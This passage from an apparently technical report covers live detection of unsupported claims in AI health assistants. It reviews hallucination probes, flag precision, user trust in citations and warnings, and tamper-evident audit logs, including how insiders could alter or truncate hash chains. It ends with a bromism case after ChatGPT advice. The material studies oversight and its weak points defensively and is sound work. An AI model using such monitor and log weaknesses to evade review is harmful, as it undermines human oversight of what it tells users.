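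The reviewer's instructions can matter even more. Fox and colleagues had one model review the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to reject any error it could reasonably excuse, and 79.0% under a lenient one. A vendor could therefore make its assistant look several times better than a rival's by changing only the reviewer's instructions.

A fair comparison needs the same questions, unit, labelling rules and reviewers. The broadcasters came close to this when they compared the BBC's results with those from its earlier study. The share of answers with a significant problem of some kind fell from 51% to 37%. But the broadcasters had to choose the common questions for the second round further in advance, so fewer were about breaking news, which assistants handle badly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

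## Flagging unsupported claims while the user reads

A live flag has to appear within seconds, because a user who asks about ibuprofen may read the reply and take a tablet within a minute. This limits how much a live checker can do and which errors it can catch, whereas auditors can spend weeks checking a sample of answers.

### When to run the check

A system can score each token as the model writes it, hold back each sentence until a checker has read it, or check the whole answer at the end.

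Scoring tokens adds almost no delay. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), small classifiers that read the model's internal values took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, compared with about 4.3 seconds for the whole answer. But the classifiers have to judge a claim before it is complete. After "Three days of ibuprofen are", for example, nobody can tell whether a source will support the sentence.

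Holding back sentences gives the checker complete claims to compare with the sources. The comparison can be quick; Alvarez and colleagues measured an average of 0.036 seconds per entailment test. Splitting an answer into claims well takes longer. ProvenanceGuard's simple rules split an answer in under a millisecond but often damage numbers, while Claimify needs up to five calls to a language model for each sentence. The system can hide some of this delay by checking one sentence while the model writes the next, so that the user reads one sentence behind the model.

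Checking an answer after it is complete lets the system use every sentence as context. But if the text is already on the screen, the user may act on it before a flag appears, and if the system hides the text until the check is done, the user must wait for both. Waiting may also improve detection only modestly. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector on growing portions of answers to multi-step exam questions, and the detector's AUC was 4.9 percentage points higher on the full text than on the first 5%.

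For health questions, a sensible compromise is to hold each sentence until a fast check finishes, then run a slower check on the complete answer and update the flags. The claim log should record when each flag appeared, because users don't see flags that appear after they close the page.

### Signs that the model is guessing

A detector with no time to consult sources can look for signs of uncertainty in the model. *Semantic entropy* does this by asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread:

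H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of an answer in group c, approximated by the share of answers in that group. Suppose the assistant is asked ten times how long someone on lisinopril can safely take ibuprofen. If five answers are three days, three are ten days and two are one day, H is about 1.03. If all ten are three days, H is 0, and the claim looks reliable even though no document supports it. Semantic entropy therefore misses errors that a model makes consistently. It also takes five to ten times as much computation as generating the answer once, according to *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026).

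A signal that takes less computation is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which the model produces anyway. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites a finding by Snel and Oh that this signal detects the first token of an invented passage with an AUC near 0.8, but does little better than chance on the tokens after it. Presumably the probability is spread over several possible names before the model starts one, and the first token then makes the rest of the name easy to predict.

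### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the values inside a neural network. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details as the model writes them. For each token i, the probe takes the list of numbers h_i that the model computes about 95% of the way through its layers, and calculates

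p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. The model already computes h_i, so the probe adds only one weighted sum per token.

To get training labels, Obeso and colleagues asked models thousands of questions that call for long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or other detail in the answers and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted details with either of the last two labels as invented.

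A wrong detail can contain correct tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training therefore came to reward a probe for giving a high score to at least one token of an invented detail, and to penalize it for giving a high score to any token of a supported detail.

They also trained a stronger version using LoRA, which adds small adjustments to the model's weights. This can change what the model writes, but a penalty during training kept the change close to zero with little loss of accuracy. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column gives the LoRA probe's recall when it wrongly flags 10% of supported details.

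| Test | Semantic entropy, AUC | Simple probe, AUC | LoRA probe, AUC | LoRA probe, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes clearly beat semantic entropy on long answers and use a fraction of the computation. They still miss more than a quarter of the invented details in those answers, and Obeso and colleagues consider them too unreliable for high-stakes use.

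Errors in the labels make these scores less reliable. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A human who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. An AUC of 0.90 therefore measures agreement with a labeller that is often wrong, and some of the probe's judgements counted as errors may be correct.

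Probes suit names and dates because the error is in specific words. Many false claims combine real things wrongly, so they contain no invented word to find. In "Three days of ibuprofen are safe for someone on lisinopril", both drugs exist and three days is an ordinary length of time. The error, if there is one, is in the relation between them. Every number in a faulty argument can likewise be real. The mathematics result suggests that the probes pick up a broader sign of error, but that test scored each solution as a whole and didn't show which step was wrong.

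These probes don't compare the text with a source, which is a more basic problem for a claim log. Obeso and colleagues did not train them to notice when an answer contradicts a document the model was given. A low score means the model's internal state resembles its state when it writes true details. The log should therefore keep that score in a separate field from the checker's verdict on support.

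### Newer detectors

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network and reported an AUC of 0.95 on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.90 for a simple probe. Recall at a 10% false-flag rate rose only from 69% to 70%, so the gain matters less than the AUC suggests. Their results table also lists the same value for AUC and accuracy, to four decimal places, for each probe, which is very unlikely and suggests a mistake.

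Two other papers look for errors in reasoning. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat error as building up over a chain of steps, and update a running score after each one. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mark faulty tokens in finished mathematical solutions. Their smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 64% on one set of problems, compared with 55% for a general reasoning model with 32 billion. It also wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, while the larger model flagged almost none. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels, so the test measures how closely a detector matches those models' judgments.

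The most useful successor for checking support is the probe in *Grounding Probes*. It reads the internal values of a separate model, the observer, while that model processes the source passages, the question and the finished answer, so it works even when a closed model wrote the answer. Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages, so it learned to detect whether a given source supports a passage rather than whether the passage is true in general.

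With four observers, the AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers in words whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUC between 0.418 and 0.728. The check took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre chip, depending on the size of the observer. It gives one score for the whole answer and doesn't locate the unsupported claim. Averaging that score with one from LettuceDetect, a detector that marks unsupported passages, raised the AUC to 0.924.

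### Why most flags can be wrong

ProvenanceGuard's precision was 0.67 in its own test, but it would fall to about 0.15 for an assistant with a base rate of 5%. The general formula, where r is the recall, f the false-flag rate and π the base rate, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A 5% base rate of unsupported claims is realistic, since Xu and colleagues found 5.2% for Google's health overviews. At that rate, only about one in seven of ProvenanceGuard's flags is correct. An answer with ten claims would get three or four flags on average, though most such answers would contain no unsupported claims.

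The table shows how the numbers change if a developer requires stronger evidence before flagging a claim. In this example, 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported.

| Checker | Recall | False-flag rate | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | 99% | 30% | 50 | 287 | 0 | 15% |
| ProvenanceGuard, less cautious version | 93% | 22% | 46 | 205 | 4 | 18% |
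| Checker with the LoRA probe's rates | 72% | 10% | 36 | 95 | 14 | 28% |
| Hypothetical strict checker | 50% | 2% | 25 | 19 | 25 | 57% |

The rows come from different detectors and tests, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't rank the products. If 5% of claims are unsupported and a detector catches 72% of them, its false-flag rate would have to fall below 4% for most of its flags to be right. None of the detectors here has been shown to achieve that on long answers.

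The effect also appears in real tests. The largest of Rathmayr and colleagues' observers had an F1 of 0.763 on a test set in which 35% of answers contained something unsupported. For the two models that made such errors in only about 10% of answers, F1 fell to 0.40. Better models' errors may also be harder to spot, but the lower base rate alone would cause a large drop. A buyer whose assistant rarely makes errors should therefore expect lower precision than the vendor's benchmark suggests.

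A developer can set different thresholds for different purposes. The claim log can store every score, while the user sees only the strongest warnings. Missing an unsupported claim about a dose or drug interaction could injure someone, so the developer can also set a lower threshold for flagging those claims than for claims about a drug's history.

### What to do with a flagged claim

The system can respond to a flag in several ways. For the invented answer's last sentence, they would look like this:

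| Response | What the user sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | The sentence, with the note "No source found" | The user may believe it anyway |
| Withhold | The answer without that sentence | The user doesn't learn that the safe duration is unknown |
| Rewrite | "None of these documents gives a safe number of days." | The rewriting model can introduce new errors |
| Abstain | "These documents don't answer your question." | The user loses the supported warnings too |

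If the checker flags a supported claim by mistake, marking the claim does less damage than removing or rewriting it, because the original text stays. Deleting the warning that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, for example, would make the answer more dangerous.

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on short factual questions by stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever the probe's score for a token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

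Alvarez and colleagues tried to repair answers that ProvenanceGuard had blocked. The repair program received the original answer, the verdict on each claim and the relevant evidence. It could rewrite a claim, correct its stated source or delete it. ProvenanceGuard then checked the new version. If something still failed, the program replaced the remaining unverified content with a cautious response that made no factual claim.

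ProvenanceGuard allowed 108 of 281 medical answers and blocked 173. The repair program resolved all 173, meaning that no unverified claim reached the user, not that the user got a useful answer. Of the 173, 144 (83%) ended in the cautious fallback and only 29 were repaired in some other way.

A second run, on 59 answers from the harder set with many similar sources, needed the fallback only twice. The program rewrote 47 answers using only the evidence and removed the blocked claims from the other ten. The process took about half a second per answer. These results look much better than the first run's, but ProvenanceGuard had blocked all 59 original answers, and in both runs it also checked the repairs. Nobody independently tested whether the new answers were complete or answered the question, and an answer that copies a few sentences from a drug label would pass even though it could be useless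 to the reader.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B to fix its own text. One probe finds details that could be false, and another estimates whether each is invented. If the second probe flags a detail, the model must decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. The researchers trained the model by rewarding good corrections and retractions.

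The complete system reduced invented details by 58%. Only 13 percentage points of that came from fixing errors directly. Another 10 came from the training, which made the model more accurate even without the probes. The other 35 came from leaving each correction in the text as the model continued writing, which apparently made it less likely to invent more details. The model also made fewer factual statements, about 59 per answer compared with 64 before.

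The probes caught 56% of the invented details, and 85% of their flags were right. Of the errors they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the 58% may partly reflect its judgments. In rare cases, repeated corrections also caused the text to degenerate. Live rewriting can evidently reduce errors a great deal, but a rewritten sentence still needs to be checked before the user sees it.

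### Tools that clinicians already use

The deployed products with the clearest documentation write up medical consultations, and they mostly help clinicians check claims themselves. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes how a clinician can highlight any text in the note to see the matching passage of the transcript, then double-click that passage to hear the original audio. This is close to a claim log with a good interface, but it doesn't flag unsupported claims as the clinician reads, so the clinician has to suspect an error first.

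Abridge also checks notes automatically before clinicians review them. It sorts each factual claim by how well the transcript supports it: direct support, reasonable inference, questionable inference, no mention or contradiction. It also grades the severity of unsupported claims as minimal, moderate or major. A developer could use those grades to interrupt a clinician for an invented allergy but not for a trivial detail about a patient's journey to the clinic.

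HLTH (2025) reports that Abridge's system caught 97% of unsupported claims in a test on more than 10,000 consultations, while GPT-4o caught 82%. Abridge ran the test on its own product, and GPT-4o is an old model. Both figures measure only recall. A hospital would also need the false-flag rate to know how often the system removes or changes something the doctor actually said.

Microsoft's Dragon Copilot answers clinicians' questions from transcripts, notes and medical references, and Microsoft advertises "clear citations" for these answers. Microsoft's documentation describes summaries of the evidence for a diagnosis, with references to the transcript and the draft note. It also describes a timeline of activities and saved versions.

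A link to a transcript doesn't guarantee that a claim is correct, because speech recognition makes mistakes too. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* describes error rates in medical transcription as "non-trivial" and proposes comparing the output of several speech models to find passages that a person should check. If the software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the note will match the transcript and the checker will pass it. Abridge's link to the audio is therefore an important safeguard if someone listens to the recording.

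### How people respond to citations and warnings

Many people don't check sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 participants ask a chatbot anything and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions.

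Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They checked the citations of only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, since people who were already suspicious would be more likely to check.

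Citations can still improve decisions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on answers with and without explanations and sources. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. The two experiments are compatible, because a citation can raise average trust and still help the minority of readers who open it catch an error.

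The evidence on warnings is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also summarizes a randomized trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with AI advice. Showing a permanent disclaimer and highlighting uncertain words each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but neither generally helped people accept good advice while rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, participants became more confident after a poor decision.

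Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran the experiment closest to a medical assistant with live flags. They showed 192 people who didn't work in medicine eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a single score for the answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind words with high model uncertainty.

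The shading made people more likely to agree with the AI, at 73% compared with 67% in the group without it. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a link for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%. Some people seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

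These results don't transfer directly to a claim log. The scores showed the model's confidence, which is often too high when the model is wrong, while a live flag would mean that a checker found no support in the sources. The three displays also looked very different, so the level of detail may not explain the results. Even so, the findings are a good reason to test a flag on users before assuming it makes them more careful.

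*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a finding that confidence scores bring users' trust closer to the system's real accuracy without improving their decisions, because users can't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Live flags with a precision of 15% would leave users in a similar position, since only about one flag in seven would be correct and users would have to open the sources to find out which. A flag should therefore link to the closest passage the checker found and show what is missing, such as "The leaflet gives this dose but no duration."

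People who can check a claim don't always check it well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but many treated a single agreeing source as enough, and some went back to the chatbot that had given them the answer. Professionals may instead become too distrustful when they see errors. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* found that summaries with checkable sources saved physicians no significant time, and that small perceived inaccuracies led some of them to ignore the summaries altogether. Frequent false flags could likewise lead people to ignore warnings.

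Flags can also make the rest of the text look safer than it is. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, describes earlier research on this "implied truth effect". When some content carried a misinformation label, people trusted unlabelled content more because they assumed it had passed a check. That research was about misinformation, but readers may naturally assume the same when an assistant underlines one sentence in red and leaves the others plain.

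Readers are partly justified in assuming that unflagged claims are supported. With the LoRA probe's rates, if 5% of all claims are unsupported, only about 1.6% of unflagged claims would be. But this figure covers only claims that the system checked, and sentences that the extractor dropped also appear without a flag. An interface can distinguish these cases by showing whether a source supports the claim, the checker found no support, or the claim was not checked.

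## Keeping a record that can be trusted later

A live flag disappears when the user closes the page. If the user later falls ill, the claim log may be the only evidence of what the assistant told them and whether they saw a warning. The log must therefore contain enough to reconstruct the answer. People who don't trust the company that keeps the log also need a way to check whether anyone has changed it.

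### What the log must contain

Some fields in the record describe the whole answer, so the system can store them once per answer. The rest describe individual claims. Laws and standards such as ISO/IEC 24970 may prescribe some of these fields, but an investigator would want all of them.

| Applies to | What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The user's request and the earlier conversation | Advice on ibuprofen is riskier if the user has mentioned lisinopril |
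| Answer | Model version, instructions and settings | Another version may answer differently |
| Answer | Every retrieved passage, cited or not | The answer may depend on a passage it doesn't cite |
| Answer | Source snapshots | Labels and web pages change |
| Claim | The claim and its original sentence | The extractor may have dropped a condition |
| Claim | Links to sources, and how the system made them | A source found afterwards had no part in the answer |
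| Claim | Verdict, score, checker version and threshold | The same score can pass one threshold and fail another |
| Claim | What the screen showed, and when | The user may have acted before the flag appeared |
| Claim | Later corrections | They show when the company knew about an error |

A model's name isn't enough to identify it. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers change a model's weights and instructions after release, and that deployers change the documents it searches. Even with an exact version number, an auditor has to trust that the provider ran that version. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model they claim to run and keep about 1 KB of internal data per token, so that an auditor can test the claim.

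Uncited passages matter for security too. Faizan and Alharthi warn that an attacker who can't alter a document could still shape an answer by influencing which passages the search returns. A log of only the cited sources would not show this.

The log should also record how the system made each link, because some methods are much less reliable than others. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that when a model listed the numbered sentences behind its answers, about half of the links could not be verified. The system in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) stores a document identifier, a section and a direct quote for each link. If the model gives no valid citation, the system looks for a similar passage. Unless the log marks these substitutes, a reader could mistake them for the model's own citations.

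*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) omits the model's written reasoning because it varies between versions and raises privacy and contractual problems. A claim log can omit it too with little loss, since the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

An entry for the last claim of the invented answer could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
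| Identifier | Answer 0412, claim 6 |
| Claim | Three days of ibuprofen are safe for someone on lisinopril |
| Stated source | None |
| Documents searched | Ibuprofen label, health record, hospital leaflet (fingerprint of each) |
| Closest passage | "Ibuprofen may reduce the effect of lisinopril." (label; found after the answer) |
| Checker | Version 2.3; score 0.08; threshold 0.65 |
| Verdict | Not supported; not contradicted |
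| Shown to the user | Sentence at 09:41:05; flag "No source found" at 09:41:12 |
| Correction | 16 March: message to the user, "Ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen" |

The user could read the sentence for seven seconds before the warning appeared. If the log held only the verdict, an investigator would probably assume that the sentence and the warning appeared together.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

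Fingerprints, like those in a source snapshot, come from a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 64 characters. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint h_i covers its own content x_i and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ x_i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two texts end to end. The example below uses invented codes, shortened to four characters.

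| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:41:05, sentence shown without a flag | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:41:12, flag shown | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | 16 March, correction sent | b09a | 42d5 |

Suppose an employee changes the time in entry 2 to 09:41:05, so that the warning seems to have appeared with the sentence. The altered entry's fingerprint is e613, which doesn't match the stored b09a. The employee can replace the stored fingerprint, but entry 3 still contains b09a. To hide the change, the employee would have to update entry 3 and recompute its fingerprint, then do the same for every later entry.

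Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain, but removing entry 3, the last one, leaves a shorter valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026) reports that its log has this weakness and that its verification routine accepts even an empty list. A company could therefore delete the correction in entry 3 to hide that it knew about the error.

### AuditWeave

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, presents a small open-source library that stores this kind of chain. It has six types of event:

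- **Source**: an original document or dataset, such as the drug label.
- **Retrieval**: the choice of passages for a question.
- **Transformation**: a change to data, such as adding up figures.
- **Inference**: a model producing an output.
- **Decision**: a conclusion or classification, such as the checker's verdict.
- **Attestation**: a person reviewing an earlier event and signing it off.

Each event links to those it depends on, so a reviewer can start from a verdict and follow the links back to the documents. None of the six event types is designed to record what the user saw, so a developer would have to fit display times and flags into one of them.

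Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list. The increase makes no practical difference, since a single entailment test in ProvenanceGuard takes about 1,600 times as long as recording an event. Verifying a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Nakrani also altered chains in 2,000 trials, 500 each for editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events. Verification detected every alteration. This confirms that the software works as designed, but is little evidence of how it would withstand a determined insider. The deletion trials presumably didn't include the last event of a chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested that case by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking the chain alone revealed the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last event.

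Nakrani acknowledges two larger limits. Someone who controls the whole store can change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain, probably within seconds, given how fast verification runs. The design also assumes that the software records events accurately. If it logs a warning that never appeared on the screen, the chain will preserve the false entry.

### Lodging the fingerprint elsewhere

The company can make rewriting detectable by giving the chain's latest fingerprint, called the head, to someone it doesn't control. If the company later changes or deletes any entry the head covers, including the last one, the new chain won't match that head.

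Bindschaedler and colleagues lodge one fingerprint for every 100 log entries. They hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the company needs to disclose only about seven other fingerprints. An injured patient's lawyer could therefore check that patient's entry without seeing anyone else's.

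The fingerprint could go to a timestamping authority, a shared public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral party. They project that recording 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. They didn't test a timestamping authority, and accept that it may be cheaper and simpler if both sides have agreed on one.

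A regulator or a contract can name such an authority before a health assistant goes into use, so a blockchain would add little there. In the EU, a timestamp from a qualified provider also carries a legal presumption of integrity, according to *Mandato* (2026).

Neither arrangement protects the newest entries. If the system records one event per second and lodges a fingerprint every 100 events, an insider has up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry unnoticed. A lodged fingerprint also cannot prove that the log is complete, because the chain remains valid even if the assistant displays an answer without sending it to the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they have not built this.

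### Recording who approved what

The entry for claim 6 records a threshold of 0.65, but not who chose it or why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log of such decisions. It covers a model's whole history, including training data, tests, release, settings changes and incidents.

The design has three layers. The *capture* layer collects events from software and from people. The *store* layer keeps them in a hash chain. The *use* layer lets auditors verify the chain, search it and export parts of it as evidence. Every event has the same basic fields, including a time, an actor, and identifiers for the model and the deployment, so an auditor can put events from different systems on one timeline.

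The main addition is to record human decisions as events too. Staff enter approvals, temporary exceptions to a rule (waivers) and formal statements (attestations), each with a responsible person, a reason and a scope. Suppose the company had lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 a week earlier because users complained about false flags. The claim log would contain the new number, while the audit trail would show who approved it and whether anyone had measured how many more unsupported claims would pass.

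Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for such a record with an invented example of a hospital that uses an AI assistant to draft visit notes. The hospital's safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, and the assistant drafted many of those patients' notes. To investigate, the office must know which version of the assistant and which templates were in use, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with few changes. In hospitals, this information is often scattered across supplier documents, software settings and emails.

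The provider and the hospital may not want to share their full logs. The design lets the provider publish a signed pointer to one of its entries, with a few harmless fields such as the model version. The hospital can store the pointer, and an auditor can later check that the two records belong together.

Ojewale and colleagues built a working prototype, but they did not test it with auditors or on a real incident. They write that replaying the hash chain confirms that nobody has cut the log short, which is true only if someone has stored the chain's latest hash elsewhere. They acknowledge that a sequence of events doesn't prove that one caused another.

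Structured fields make such logs much easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

### A shared vocabulary

Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standard format for recording the origin of individual outputs. The closest general vocabulary is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium, whose core document is W3C's *PROV-DM*. It describes the history of anything in terms of three types:

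- An *entity* is a thing with fixed aspects, in the words of an overview by Dublin Core. The drug label and the claim are entities, and each new version of the label is another one.
- An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as one run of the checker.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, such as the hospital or a piece of software.

Named relations connect them. The documentation of prov, a Python library for the format, lists *used*, *wasGeneratedBy*, *wasDerivedFrom* and *wasAssociatedWith*. For the invented answer, the model's run *used* the label, and the claim *wasGeneratedBy* that run.

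The model may have written a supported claim from memory, so recording that the claim *wasDerivedFrom* its source could be wrong. PROV has no relation that means "supports", so a developer has to define one.

### Storage and pages that vanish

Fingerprints take up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues' log needs 512 bytes per event. In *VCT*, a system for verifiable conversation records (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), fingerprints and signatures added only 0.9% to exchanges with about 21 KB of text and file details. A million such exchanges a day would fill less than 8 terabytes a year. Retrieved documents would add to this, but the system can store each version once and refer to it by its fingerprint. *IMMACULATE* proposes keeping internal data that would take far more space, about 500 KB for a 500-token answer, and deleting it after a set period unless the user asks for an audit.

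Storing a fingerprint instead of a copy works only if someone else reliably keeps the document. AuditWeave offers this option for confidential files, and it suits a hospital record because the hospital must keep the original anyway. If a web page vanishes, its fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't restore the text.

A web archive doesn't fully solve this. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested the usual method, which is to hash an archived page repeatedly and compare the results, and found it unsuitable. Many pages have parts that change each time they load, so a different hash doesn't prove that anyone altered the passage that matters. This is another reason to store the exact text that the checker read and hash that.

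### Health data and deletion requests

A log that can't change can still allow users to have their data deleted. The sensitive text is usually encrypted and kept outside the chain, with only its fingerprint in the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a scheduled process clears the encrypted text of old entries, marks them as redacted and records the redaction as a new event. The entries and their fingerprints stay, so the chain can still be verified. An investigator can then prove that the system made a certain decision at a certain time, but can no longer read the text behind it.

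A fingerprint can reveal a short text. A blood-pressure reading has perhaps 20,000 plausible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the one that matches. Mixing a secret random value into each fingerprint prevents this, provided the company destroys that value when it destroys the text.

Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so an operator can open three entries for an auditor without exposing the others. But deleting one event's key doesn't make its entry permanently unreadable, because the operator can derive the key again. A court that obtains the batch key can also read the whole batch. A company that expects deletion requests would do better to create an independent key for each user.

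Encryption may not satisfy the law indefinitely. In July, the European Data Protection Board published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports the Board's warning that deleting a key protects data only until someone breaks the encryption. This is a serious problem on a blockchain, where nobody can remove the encrypted text, but the operator of a private log can delete the text along with the key.

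Corrections raise a similar difficulty, because a log normally keeps the wrong entry and adds a new one. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the European Data Protection Board accepts that the right to have data corrected may sometimes require erasing the old version. A developer should therefore be able to erase the text of a single entry and leave its place in the chain intact.

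None of these designs resolves the conflict between protecting users' privacy and keeping the full text long enough to investigate an injury. Keeping only the flagged answers would be a poor compromise, because it would mean deleting the answers in which the checker missed an unsupported claim.

### Who may read it

People tell assistants things they would tell a doctor, but the law doesn't necessarily treat the record as confidential. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that this applies to conversations about health. In December 2026, a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Canada confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*,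 2026).

Access inside the industry is also disputed. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A claim log would give such reviewers more to read, including passages from health records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording every export of the log, so auditors can also see who has looked at the evidence.

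### Who should hold the record

| Holder | What its record can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Model version, settings, searches | It can alter or delete evidence against itself |
| Deploying organisation, such as a hospital | Health record, staff approvals, what the screen showed | It may not see inside the provider's system, and may itself be at fault |
| User | The question, the answer and any flags | Screenshots are easy to forge, and the user has no data from the checker |
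| Third party | That the log existed in a certain form at a certain time | A full copy would expose the health data to one more organisation |

Courts are already dealing with the risk of leaving everything with the provider. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the *New York Times* and other publishers have asked a judge to penalize OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs that mattered to their copyright case. Whether or not the accusation is true, a log whose head is lodged with an independent party would make such a dispute easier to settle.

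Users also have difficulty proving what a conversation contained. Xing and colleagues note that people can edit exported text, and that a shared link often leads to a page the provider can still change. In their system, the user's device and the provider both sign a fingerprint covering all of the user's conversations, so neither can later deny what it signed. If the user deletes a conversation, a marker containing its old fingerprint takes its place. The user's devices also compare signed fingerprints, which reveals whether the provider has shown them different histories.

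The prototype passed all its security tests, but the researchers ran it on one computer without a real network or model. The prototype records only questions, answers, settings and attached files, so a developer would have to extend it to record the retrieved passages, verdicts and flags.

A sensible division is for the provider and the hospital each to keep full records of their own part, and for a timestamping authority to hold only fingerprints. The user should receive a signed copy of each answer with its flags, along with any secret value needed to check the fingerprint. That copy can still be verified after the provider deletes its own.

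## Investigating a harm with the claim log

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, when the normal maximum is 7.3 mg/L. He hallucinated, tried to escape and spent three weeks in hospital.

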